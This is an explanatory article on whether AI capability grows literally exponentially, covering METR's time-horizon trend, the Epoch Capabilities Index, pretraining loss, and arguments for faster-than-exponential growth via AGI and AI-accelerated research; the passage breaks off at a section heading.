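# Is AI progress literally exponential? Growth curves, their critics and the limits of exact forecasts

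## What "exponential" means and how AI capability is measured

Exponential growth is growth by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Money in an account with a fixed interest rate grows this way, and a colony of bacteria does for a while. Researchers, executives and journalists often say that artificial intelligence (AI) is improving exponentially. Some mean literally that a measured quantity keeps doubling at regular intervals. Others mean only that AI is getting better very fast. People who have examined the literal claim disagree about it. Some think that AI's abilities grow at a steady exponential rate, some that they grow faster than that, some that growth will slow and level off, and some that progress is fast but follows no exact law.

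A single article can use both senses. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* explains the word as "number keeps going up faster", and later describes exponential curves by "their steadily repeated doublings". Only the second description is specific to exponential growth. A ball dropped from a roof falls farther in each second than in the one before, but the total distance it has fallen does not grow exponentially. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) moves from the exact sense to the loose one. The chart behind the story plots the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, and the story describes a doubling of that length as AI "getting twice as good". Whether "good" can double depends on what one counts.

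The difference matters because a literal exponential law gives dates that people can check. If AI can handle one-hour tasks today and that length doubles every six months, it will handle 40-hour tasks after a little over five doublings, or in about two years and eight months. The loose claim is only that AI will handle longer tasks later than it does now, which is too vague to plan around and very hard to prove wrong.

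### Four growth curves

Linear growth adds a fixed amount per unit of time. Its formula is y = a + bt, where a is the starting value, b the amount added per year and t the time in years.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over each equal period of time. Its value at time t is y = a × 2^(t/d), where a is the starting value and d is the doubling time. Textbooks often write the same curve as y = a × e^(kt), with d equal to about 0.69/k. Exponential growth can be slow. A quantity that grows by 10% a year is growing exponentially, but it takes a little over seven years to double.

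Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, y = aT/(T − t), which reaches infinity at the finite date T. If T is six years away, the first doubling takes three years, the next eighteen months and the one after that nine months. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a slightly more general version, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), as one of its candidate curves for AI data. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic law can hold only up to some point before the date when it reaches infinity.

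Logistic growth produces an S-curve: y = K/(1 + c × 2^(−t/d)). Here K is the ceiling, c sets the starting value, and d is the doubling time the curve would have without a ceiling.

All four curves start at 1. The linear curve adds 1 a year, the exponential curve doubles every year, the hyperbolic curve grows toward infinity as it nears year 6, and the logistic curve levels off as it approaches 100.

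| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 3 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 6 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | infinite | 39.3 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | none | 91.2 |

The hyperbolic curve stays below the exponential one until about five weeks before the end. A curve's type determines how its growth rate changes, but its value at any given moment also depends on the other numbers in the formula.

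The logistic column stays close to the exponential one for the first three years because a logistic quantity grows at the full exponential rate multiplied by (1 − y/K), the share of the ceiling still unused. It grows at 99% of the exponential rate when it is at 1% of the ceiling, and at half the rate when it reaches half the ceiling. The halfway mark is the inflection point, where yearly gains stop rising and begin to shrink, and in the table it falls after about 6.6 years. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 would change the value at year 3 only from 7.5 to 7.9, against 8 for the pure exponential.

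Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 50 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition, and the exponential formula becomes log y = log a + (t/d) × log 2. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. Hyperbolic growth bends upward. Logistic growth starts out straight and then bends toward the horizontal, while linear growth flattens from the beginning, since adding 1 to 10 is a smaller proportional gain than adding 1 to 2.

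The meaning of a fitted curve depends on whether the data are already logarithms. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of one of its measures before fitting any curves, so a straight line there means exponential growth in the original units. If the logged data instead grow exponentially, the original quantity is growing double-exponentially, which is much faster because its doubling time keeps shrinking.

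### Why percentages will not do

Exponential growth requires a quantity that can keep growing, but benchmark scores, the most familiar measure of AI, have a maximum. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. A score can double from 10% to 20% to 40% to 80%, but it can't double again because it can't exceed 100%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release, meaning that the leading models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Tests can also fail to separate models at the bottom of the scale. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would score zero on the very hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and so would its weaker predecessor. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that scores of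 0% and 100% seldom mean complete inability and mastery. Slower gains near the top of a benchmark therefore don't prove that the models are improving more slowly. Researchers who want to track AI over many years have looked instead for measures without a maximum score. Most of the argument about exponential growth relies on three of them.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their capability by how long people take to do the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format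 to another, using only examples as a guide, takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take a working day or more.

METR found these times by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the work. On the main group of tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI models, and their screens and sound were recorded to discourage cheating. On these tasks they also earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating the other testers' times. The length of a task is the geometric mean of its successful times (the nth root of the product of n times), so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR's own staff timed the tasks that take under a minute. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no successful timed attempt to use, so they estimated the length.

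The task lengths are only approximate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts 80% of individual attempts within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Throwing out the failed attempts also lowers the models' measured horizons, which rose by 28 to 47% when ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) accounted for them.

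Each AI model then tries each task several times, and each try counts as a pass or a fail. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR describes the decline with a formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds and t is the time the task takes a human. The other two numbers, h and β, are specific to the model and are fitted to make its record of passes and fails as likely as possible. The function σ is the logistic S-curve again, but here it varies with task length instead of calendar time, and its ceiling is a success rate of 100%.

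If a model has h = 2 hours and β = 1, its chance of success on a two-hour task is 50%, because the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 0.5. On a half-hour task, the difference between the natural logarithms is log 4, about 1.39, and the chance of success is 80%. On an eight-hour task it is 20%. The value h is thus the model's 50% time horizon, and its 80% time horizon is half an hour. The value of β determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 2, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be one hour. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a β of about 1.

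To study growth, they plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The formula for a single model also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) set out to relax this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

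The time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people, not by how long the AI can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project may need much less time.

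A shortage of long tasks limits how large an h METR can measure, although the formula sets no upper limit. METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) but still warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. METR estimates that the update's new tasks would take people far longer, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

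### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI dealt with saturation differently, by combining ordinary benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different tests.

Suppose model A took only an easy test and scored 90%, while model B took only a hard one and scored 50%. These results alone don't show which model is better. But suppose model C took both tests, scoring 95% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. C beat A, and B beat C, so B is probably better than A even though they took no test in common. If enough models take overlapping sets of tests, researchers can estimate the strength of every model and the difficulty of every test together.

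Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as score = σ(α(C − D)). C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should therefore score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

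A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation does not use release dates, so the index's shape over time does not come from an assumption about time. Because Epoch AI refits everything jointly, new results can slightly change a model's ECI after its release.

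ECI has no maximum and no natural zero. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 scores 15% higher on this scale, but on the original scale of Ho and colleagues the same two models differed by between 35% and 46%, depending on the version of Claude. Neither percentage is meaningful, because both depend on where the zero is placed. Scores can be compared by their differences but not by their ratios, so it makes no sense to ask whether ECI itself doubles at regular intervals.

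The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no true zero, but it can be compared with METR's time horizon, which does. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that relation holds, the same progress appears as a straight line in ECI and an exponential curve in hours. Whether either is the natural unit of capability is disputed.

### Pretraining loss

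The third measure, pretraining loss, uses text instead of tasks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one quarter the loss would be 1.39.

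Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In the two examples it is 2 and 4, as if the model were guessing among two or four equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes prediction as compression, since text that a model predicts well needs fewer bits to store. Pachocki argues that progress in training better compressors is the key to understanding AI progress generally.

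Measuring loss requires no human testers, and loss has no maximum score for models to cluster near. It does have a floor, because text can't be predicted perfectly, but nobody knows where that floor is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the difficulties that Pachocki concedes.

Loss figures are also hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the test text and on how each model splits text into tokens. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase. A model that uses longer tokens has more to predict at each step, which by itself makes its loss per token look worse. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* (Taylor and McCoy) tries to correct for these differences in tokens.

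The largest omission from pretraining loss is the effect of training that happens afterward. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other skills, at this stage, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

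## The view that capability grows at a steady exponential rate

The literal claim is that AI's abilities double at regular intervals and will keep doubling at the same intervals for some years. METR's time horizon is the best measure for testing this because, unlike ECI, it can double, and because it reflects the training after pretraining, which pretraining loss leaves out. METR's measurements now cover models from GPT-2, released in February 2019, to those of late 2026.

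### The March 2025 study

Before Kwa and colleagues found the seven-month trend that made the time horizon famous, they looked at only the longer tasks and nine models from 2023 and 2024, and got a doubling time of about six months with very wide error bars. Using the 2024 models alone, they got about three months. They concluded that such a short record could not support a forecast.

The team extended the measurements back to older models by adding shorter tasks. GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail every task that takes a person more than a minute, and the shortest tasks in the original collection took about that long, so these models' horizons couldn't be measured. The team therefore wrote 66 tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less, finishing them before seeing how any AI performed. With these included, GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, had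 one of 59 minutes.

Across 13 models, the fitted horizon doubled every 212 days, or about every seven months. Resampling the tasks and the models' attempts 10,000 times gave a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. As a rough check, a horizon that starts at two seconds and doubles every 212 days reaches about 45 minutes by the release date of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not far from the measured 59 minutes. A fit to only the longer tasks and the models from 2023 onward gave a doubling time of 191 days, and extending that line back to 2019 matched the six-year trend well. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the horizons to about a fifth of their length, but they still doubled every 213 days.

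METR also tried other curves on the models released up to March 2025, and reports that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It left out a logistic curve because growth in the horizon has shown no sign of slowing. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but there may still be one, since an S-curve with a high enough ceiling can fit the same points.

Kwa and colleagues then extended the line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The forecast depends far more on the slope of the line than on its height. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a month. At 218 days per doubling, a one-month horizon would come 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the wait would grow by one doubling, about seven months,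 whereas a true doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years.

### The revisions of 2026

METR revised the series in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, amended 53 and moved the tests to new software. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest.

By then, newer models had already shortened the doubling time in the original series from 212 days to 196. The revised series also gave 196 days, partly on the basis of old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. But the revision shortened the doubling time for recent models, from 165 days to 131 for those released since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024.

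These drops came from lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. If so, the size of the recent speed-up depends partly on which tasks are in the collection.

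Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table lists selected models up to that point. The first three horizons come from the original tasks and the others from the revised ones.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
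| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the tests had become nearly too easy to measure the models' horizons. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original series took people eight hours or less. A model that passes almost all of them could have a horizon of ten hours or fifty.

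Kinniment and colleagues raised that limit in November 2026 by adding longer tasks. Their update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes, a year at that rate would give a horizon of about 54 hours, while a year at the old seven-month doubling rate would give about 17. A 40-hour working week is closer to the first figure.

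### Why growth might be exponential

A straight line on a logarithmic chart is more convincing if there is a reason for it. The usual reason is that the inputs to AI also grow exponentially, and the most important of these is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose that the horizon h is a power of compute C:

h = k × C^a

Here k is a constant, and a determines how strongly the horizon responds to compute. If a is 1, doubling compute doubles the horizon. If a is 0.5, it takes four times the compute. Now suppose that compute itself doubles every d months, so that C = C₀ × 2^(t/d), where C₀ is the starting amount. Substituting this into the first formula gives:

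h = k × C₀^a × 2^(at/d)

The horizon is then exponential too, and it doubles every d/a months.

Kwa and colleagues cite an Epoch AI figure that the compute used to train the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025. That is about 4.5-fold a year, or a doubling every five and a half months. If the horizon is proportional to compute raised to the power a, then a must be about 0.8 for the horizon to double every seven months, and a tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon about sixfold. They also cite a slower range, in which compute doubles every six to ten months, which would put a between roughly 0.9 and 1.4.

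One simple model of why the horizon might be a power of compute treats a task as a chain of steps, each with a small chance ε of a fatal mistake. The chance of getting through n steps is (1 − ε)^n, which falls to one half at about n = 0.69/ε. An AI that fails on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and one that fails on 0.5% has the same chance at about 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if each doubling of compute cuts the error rate by the same proportion, the horizon grows as a power of compute.

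This model is too simple. It implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but the measured ratio is closer to a fifth. AI agents can also recover from mistakes, and they have become better at it. Kwa and colleagues had people read through failed attempts and found that 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. But the model shows how steady improvement in reliability can produce exponential growth in task length.

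A larger weakness of the derivation is that any two quantities that grow exponentially over time satisfy a power law with each other, whether or not one causes the other. A country's exports and its stock of published books would do so if both grew at steady percentage rates. The good fit between horizon and compute from 2019 to 2025 is therefore weak evidence that compute caused the growth in horizon, and the value of 0.8 includes the effect of everything else that improved over those years. Better evidence would come from comparing models of the same date that used different amounts of compute, or from a period when compute growth changed.

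If compute is responsible, a slowdown in its growth slows the horizon's growth proportionally. Suppose compute begins to double every 11 months instead of every five and a half. With a still at 0.8, the horizon's doubling time goes from seven months to 14, and three years of growth multiply the horizon by about six instead of 35. If compute instead rises by a fixed amount each year, the horizon stops growing exponentially too. Compute that starts at one unit and gains one unit a year doubles in the first year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four.

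Kwa and colleagues were unsure whether training compute could grow by many more factors of ten within five years. They expected limits on compute to slow the growth of the time horizon somewhat, with better algorithms making up part of the loss. An algorithm that needs half the compute for the same result has the same effect as twice the compute, so the growth rates of compute and efficiency add. For example, if compute doubles every six months and efficiency every 12, their combined effect doubles every four months. If compute then slows to doubling every 24 months, the combined effect doubles every eight, which is half the earlier growth rate. This assumes that research on algorithms keeps its pace with less compute for experiments.

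### The case for extending the line

People who extrapolate the trend rely more on past data than on this theory. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a September 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, the METR researcher calls the trend "extremely robust" but says there are big questions about how long it will continue.

It is fair to call the slope "robust". The long-run doubling time held up with the new tasks and new software of January 2026. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, no method of handling the uncertain human times changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and an error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

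The slope is more reliable than the horizons because it is measured on a logarithmic scale. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, and the line moves up without getting steeper. Only an error whose relative size changes with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler describes one such error that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

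An error in the longest time horizons would distort the recent trend much more than the whole trend. From GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about 11 times, so if the last horizon were overstated by a factor of two, ten of those doublings would still be real. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled only 2.4 times, in nine months. If one of those doublings were false, the doubling time would rise from under four months to over six. Because METR mostly estimated the lengths of its longest tasks, the six-year trend is better supported than the recent speed-up.

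Other sets of tasks also show exponential growth, though at different rates. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from public software projects, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on the tasks in their main study. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too short for its easiest problems, which would make weak models look weaker and growth look faster. METR reports similar trends in fields outside software, but with horizons of very different lengths.

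Defenders also point out that the trend has continued despite plausible reasons to expect a stall. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues suggested that the fast growth since 2024 might have come from training models to act as agents, meaning to carry out long sequences of steps. This could be a one-time boost, with growth slowing once developers had used up the easy gains. Twenty months later, the horizon had gone from an hour to about a working week, and its doubling time was still under four months.

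People who expected a sudden jump were also wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen a reasonable case for horizons of eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 came out that month, and its horizon was under four hours even when later measured on the revised tasks. Larger training runs had sped up growth somewhat but had not produced a very large jump.

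This is decent evidence for the next doubling or two, but much weaker evidence for the next ten. A quantity on an S-curve also passes every test of this kind until it nears the inflection point, and people who predict a stall too early may still be right that one will come. Growth in compute is the thing to watch, because the theory ties the trend to it and that growth has not stopped for any long period so far.

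### One exponential or several

The main objection is that exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but in the same data the doubling time seems to have fallen from seven months to less than four.

| Source | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 only | 104 days |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 only | about 185 days |
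| ryan_greenblatt | January to August 2025 | about 135 days |
| METR, revised tasks | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days |
| METR, revised tasks | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days |
| Faisal, on the November 2026 update | recent models | about 110 days |

The change is large enough to make forecasts inaccurate. Cotra calculates that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by February of that year.

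Defenders answer that growth was close to exponential within each of two periods, with a slower rate until about 2023 or 2024 and a faster one after companies changed how they train models. Epoch AI also finds that progress accelerated on three of its measures, mostly in programming and mathematics.

The reply is partly right. The estimates in the table don't fall in an orderly way, as they would if the doubling time were shrinking smoothly. Two of them cover the 2024 models and differ by 81 days, which shows how much an estimate over a short window depends on the choice of models and tasks. Growth was uneven in the earliest years too, with the horizon doubling about every 11 months between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and about every five months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The latest doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days that METR found in January for models since 2024. The tasks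 differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits a single change of pace better than continuous acceleration.

But the reply's "close to exponential in each period" is a much weaker claim than "exponential", because almost any smooth curve looks straight on a logarithmic chart over a short enough stretch. The original claim was useful because one number, the doubling time, described both the past and the future. If that number can halve when training methods change, a forecast also needs a judgment about whether methods will change again, which the compute formula doesn't provide. With *a* at 0.8, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would require compute to double about every three months, far faster than any of the rates that Kwa and colleagues cite for the years since GPT-2. If compute did not grow that fast, *a* must have roughly doubled, which means it is not a constant.

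Steady exponential growth in task length, measured in human hours, means steady progress only if each doubling is about equally hard for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian find that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for the models, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models progressed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which may account for some of the fast growth in those years. It can't account for the later growth from one hour to about 40 hours, because difficulty rises steadily again over those lengths.

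The steady view is therefore easiest to defend as a narrower claim, that the horizon has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 2024 and will keep that rate while its causes last. Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether they use the recent rate or the old one. From a horizon of 40 hours, reaching a working month would take about two doublings, or a little over seven months at the recent rate and a little over 14 at the old one. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 20 months at the recent rate and more than three years at the old one.

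## The view that growth is faster than exponential

Other forecasters expect doubling times to keep shrinking instead of settling at a new value. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, puts about 90% on the time horizon growing faster than exponentially relative to the resources that go into AI. He says this belief hardly depends on past data. His main reason is an argument about the horizon of an AI that can do everything people can. A separate argument, about AI speeding up AI research, is a reason to expect growth to be faster than exponential over time as well.

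### A horizon without limit

In the paper that introduced the horizon measure, Kwa and colleagues argued that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ever built, the horizon must grow faster than any exponential on the way there. AGI here means an AI that can do every task expert humans can do, with a success rate of at least 80%. Its 80% horizon would be infinite, because no task would be long enough to push its success rate below 80%, while an exponential curve has a finite value at every date.

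In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) sees no reason for the time horizon to become infinite, because a person given an unimaginable number of years could accomplish a great deal. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that people use "task length" in two senses. If length means difficulty, such as the number of steps in a task, then some tasks will always be too hard for any AI. But METR defines length by the time people need, so an AI with an infinite horizon only has to succeed often enough at the tasks people can do.

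The authors also require the AI to work as fast as people do and to use no more than its share of computing power. They then consider three ways the success rate of a very advanced AI might change with task length. It might rise, because a longer task comes with a larger budget, or it might fall but level off above 80%. In both cases the 80% horizon is infinite. The success rate might instead drop below 80% on extremely long tasks, in which case the horizon is finite and the argument fails. The authors think this last case is less likely but take it seriously.

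To test their intuition, they imagine human programmers who run 100 times faster than normal and can therefore make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If an ordinary attempt succeeds 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmers can recognise a success. Success is easy to recognise when a program has to pass a test, but much harder when a two-year project has to turn out well.

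In METR's formula for success rates, β measures how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. As long as β is above zero, the success rate falls toward zero on long enough tasks, so an infinite horizon would require β to fall to zero, which would appear in the data as a flattening of the curve. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, which means it succeeds on about 99% of one-minute tasks. A later model with half that β but the same success rate on one-minute tasks would have a horizon of 240 hours. Halving β again would raise the horizon to about 1,700 working years. Lifland expects to see this flattening eventually, but said in the interview that it did not seem to have started.

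The argument also doesn't establish when growth would become faster than exponential. Growth could stay exponential until shortly before AGI and then jump. Lifland thinks a sudden jump is unlikely, because the skills that matter for long tasks carry over from one task to another. To get from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, an AI has to learn many separate pieces of knowledge. But an AI that can already do 100-year tasks is good at planning, dividing up work and correcting its mistakes, and getting slightly better at these would help with nearly every part of a 500-year task.

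titotal doubts this, particularly for language models, which learn from examples. Tutorials for short jobs are plentiful, and an amateur can get through a week's work by following them, whereas a year-long job usually needs someone with years of experience. Neither side has measurements to offer. Lifland's own guess is that the effect becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months, and METR's measurements have only just reached a working week.

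### The feedback loop

The other argument concerns the people and machines that do AI research. If AI does some of this work, better AI makes the research go faster, and faster research produces better AI. A common way to model the loop is the equation

dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The number ε determines the type of growth. If ε is zero, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If ε is above zero, doubling A more than doubles the rate, so each doubling takes less time than the last and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If ε is below zero, each doubling takes longer than the last, and growth is slower than exponential. At ε = −1, the rate of improvement is constant, and growth is linear.

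The doubling time is proportional to A divided by dA/dt, which is A^(−ε)/k. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the previous one. If ε = 1, the doubling time halves with each doubling, which is hyperbolic growth. If ε is about 0.15, it shrinks by 10% with each doubling.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses economists' models of innovation to explain where ε might come from. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given set of computers can do. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling the number of automated researchers. But researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work, so twice as many produce only 2^λ times as much, where λ is at most 1. Good ideas also get harder to find, so each time A doubles, the percentage improvement that the same researchers can make in a year falls by a factor of 2^φ. Together, these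 effects give ε = λ − φ.

If λ is 0.8 and φ is 0.5, then ε is 0.3 and each doubling takes 19% less time than the last. If ideas run out faster and φ is 1, then ε is −0.2 and each doubling takes 15% longer. Whether research explodes or gradually slows depends on the difference between λ and φ, which are both hard to measure.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to find out whether λ or φ is larger. In the equation, if research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, efficiency grows λ/φ times as fast as effort. So if efficiency has been growing faster than effort, λ is larger than φ and the loop should accelerate. The paper estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, roughly midway between estimates of eight months for training them and four for running them. It concludes that efficiency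 has probably grown faster than research effort.

Measuring research effort by the number of human researchers is a weak point in the comparison. Those researchers also had more and more computers for their experiments, so whatever the extra computers contributed is counted as the researchers' work. Automated researchers working with a fixed stock of computers might achieve less than the past record suggests.

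### How much a few per cent can matter

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. If each takes 5% less time, they fit into 4/0.05, or 80 months. In general, the time until the quantity becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. The table shows how many times larger a quantity becomes in each case, compared with ordinary exponential growth.

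| Time passed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each takes 5% less time | Each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 years | 64 | 124 | 415 |
| 3 years | 512 | 3,200 | 3.8 million |
| 40 months | 1,024 | 11,700 | infinite |
| 80 months | 1.05 million | infinite | none |

Starting from a 40-hour horizon, three years of growth would give a horizon of about ten working years in the exponential case and about 76,000 working years in the 10% case. After one year, however, the three columns differ by less than a third, while METR's 95% interval for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 spans more than a factor of 12. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a year of such measurements whether each doubling takes 5% or 10% less time than the last. The date when the horizon becomes infinite differs by more than three years between those two cases.

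### Where the loop could weaken

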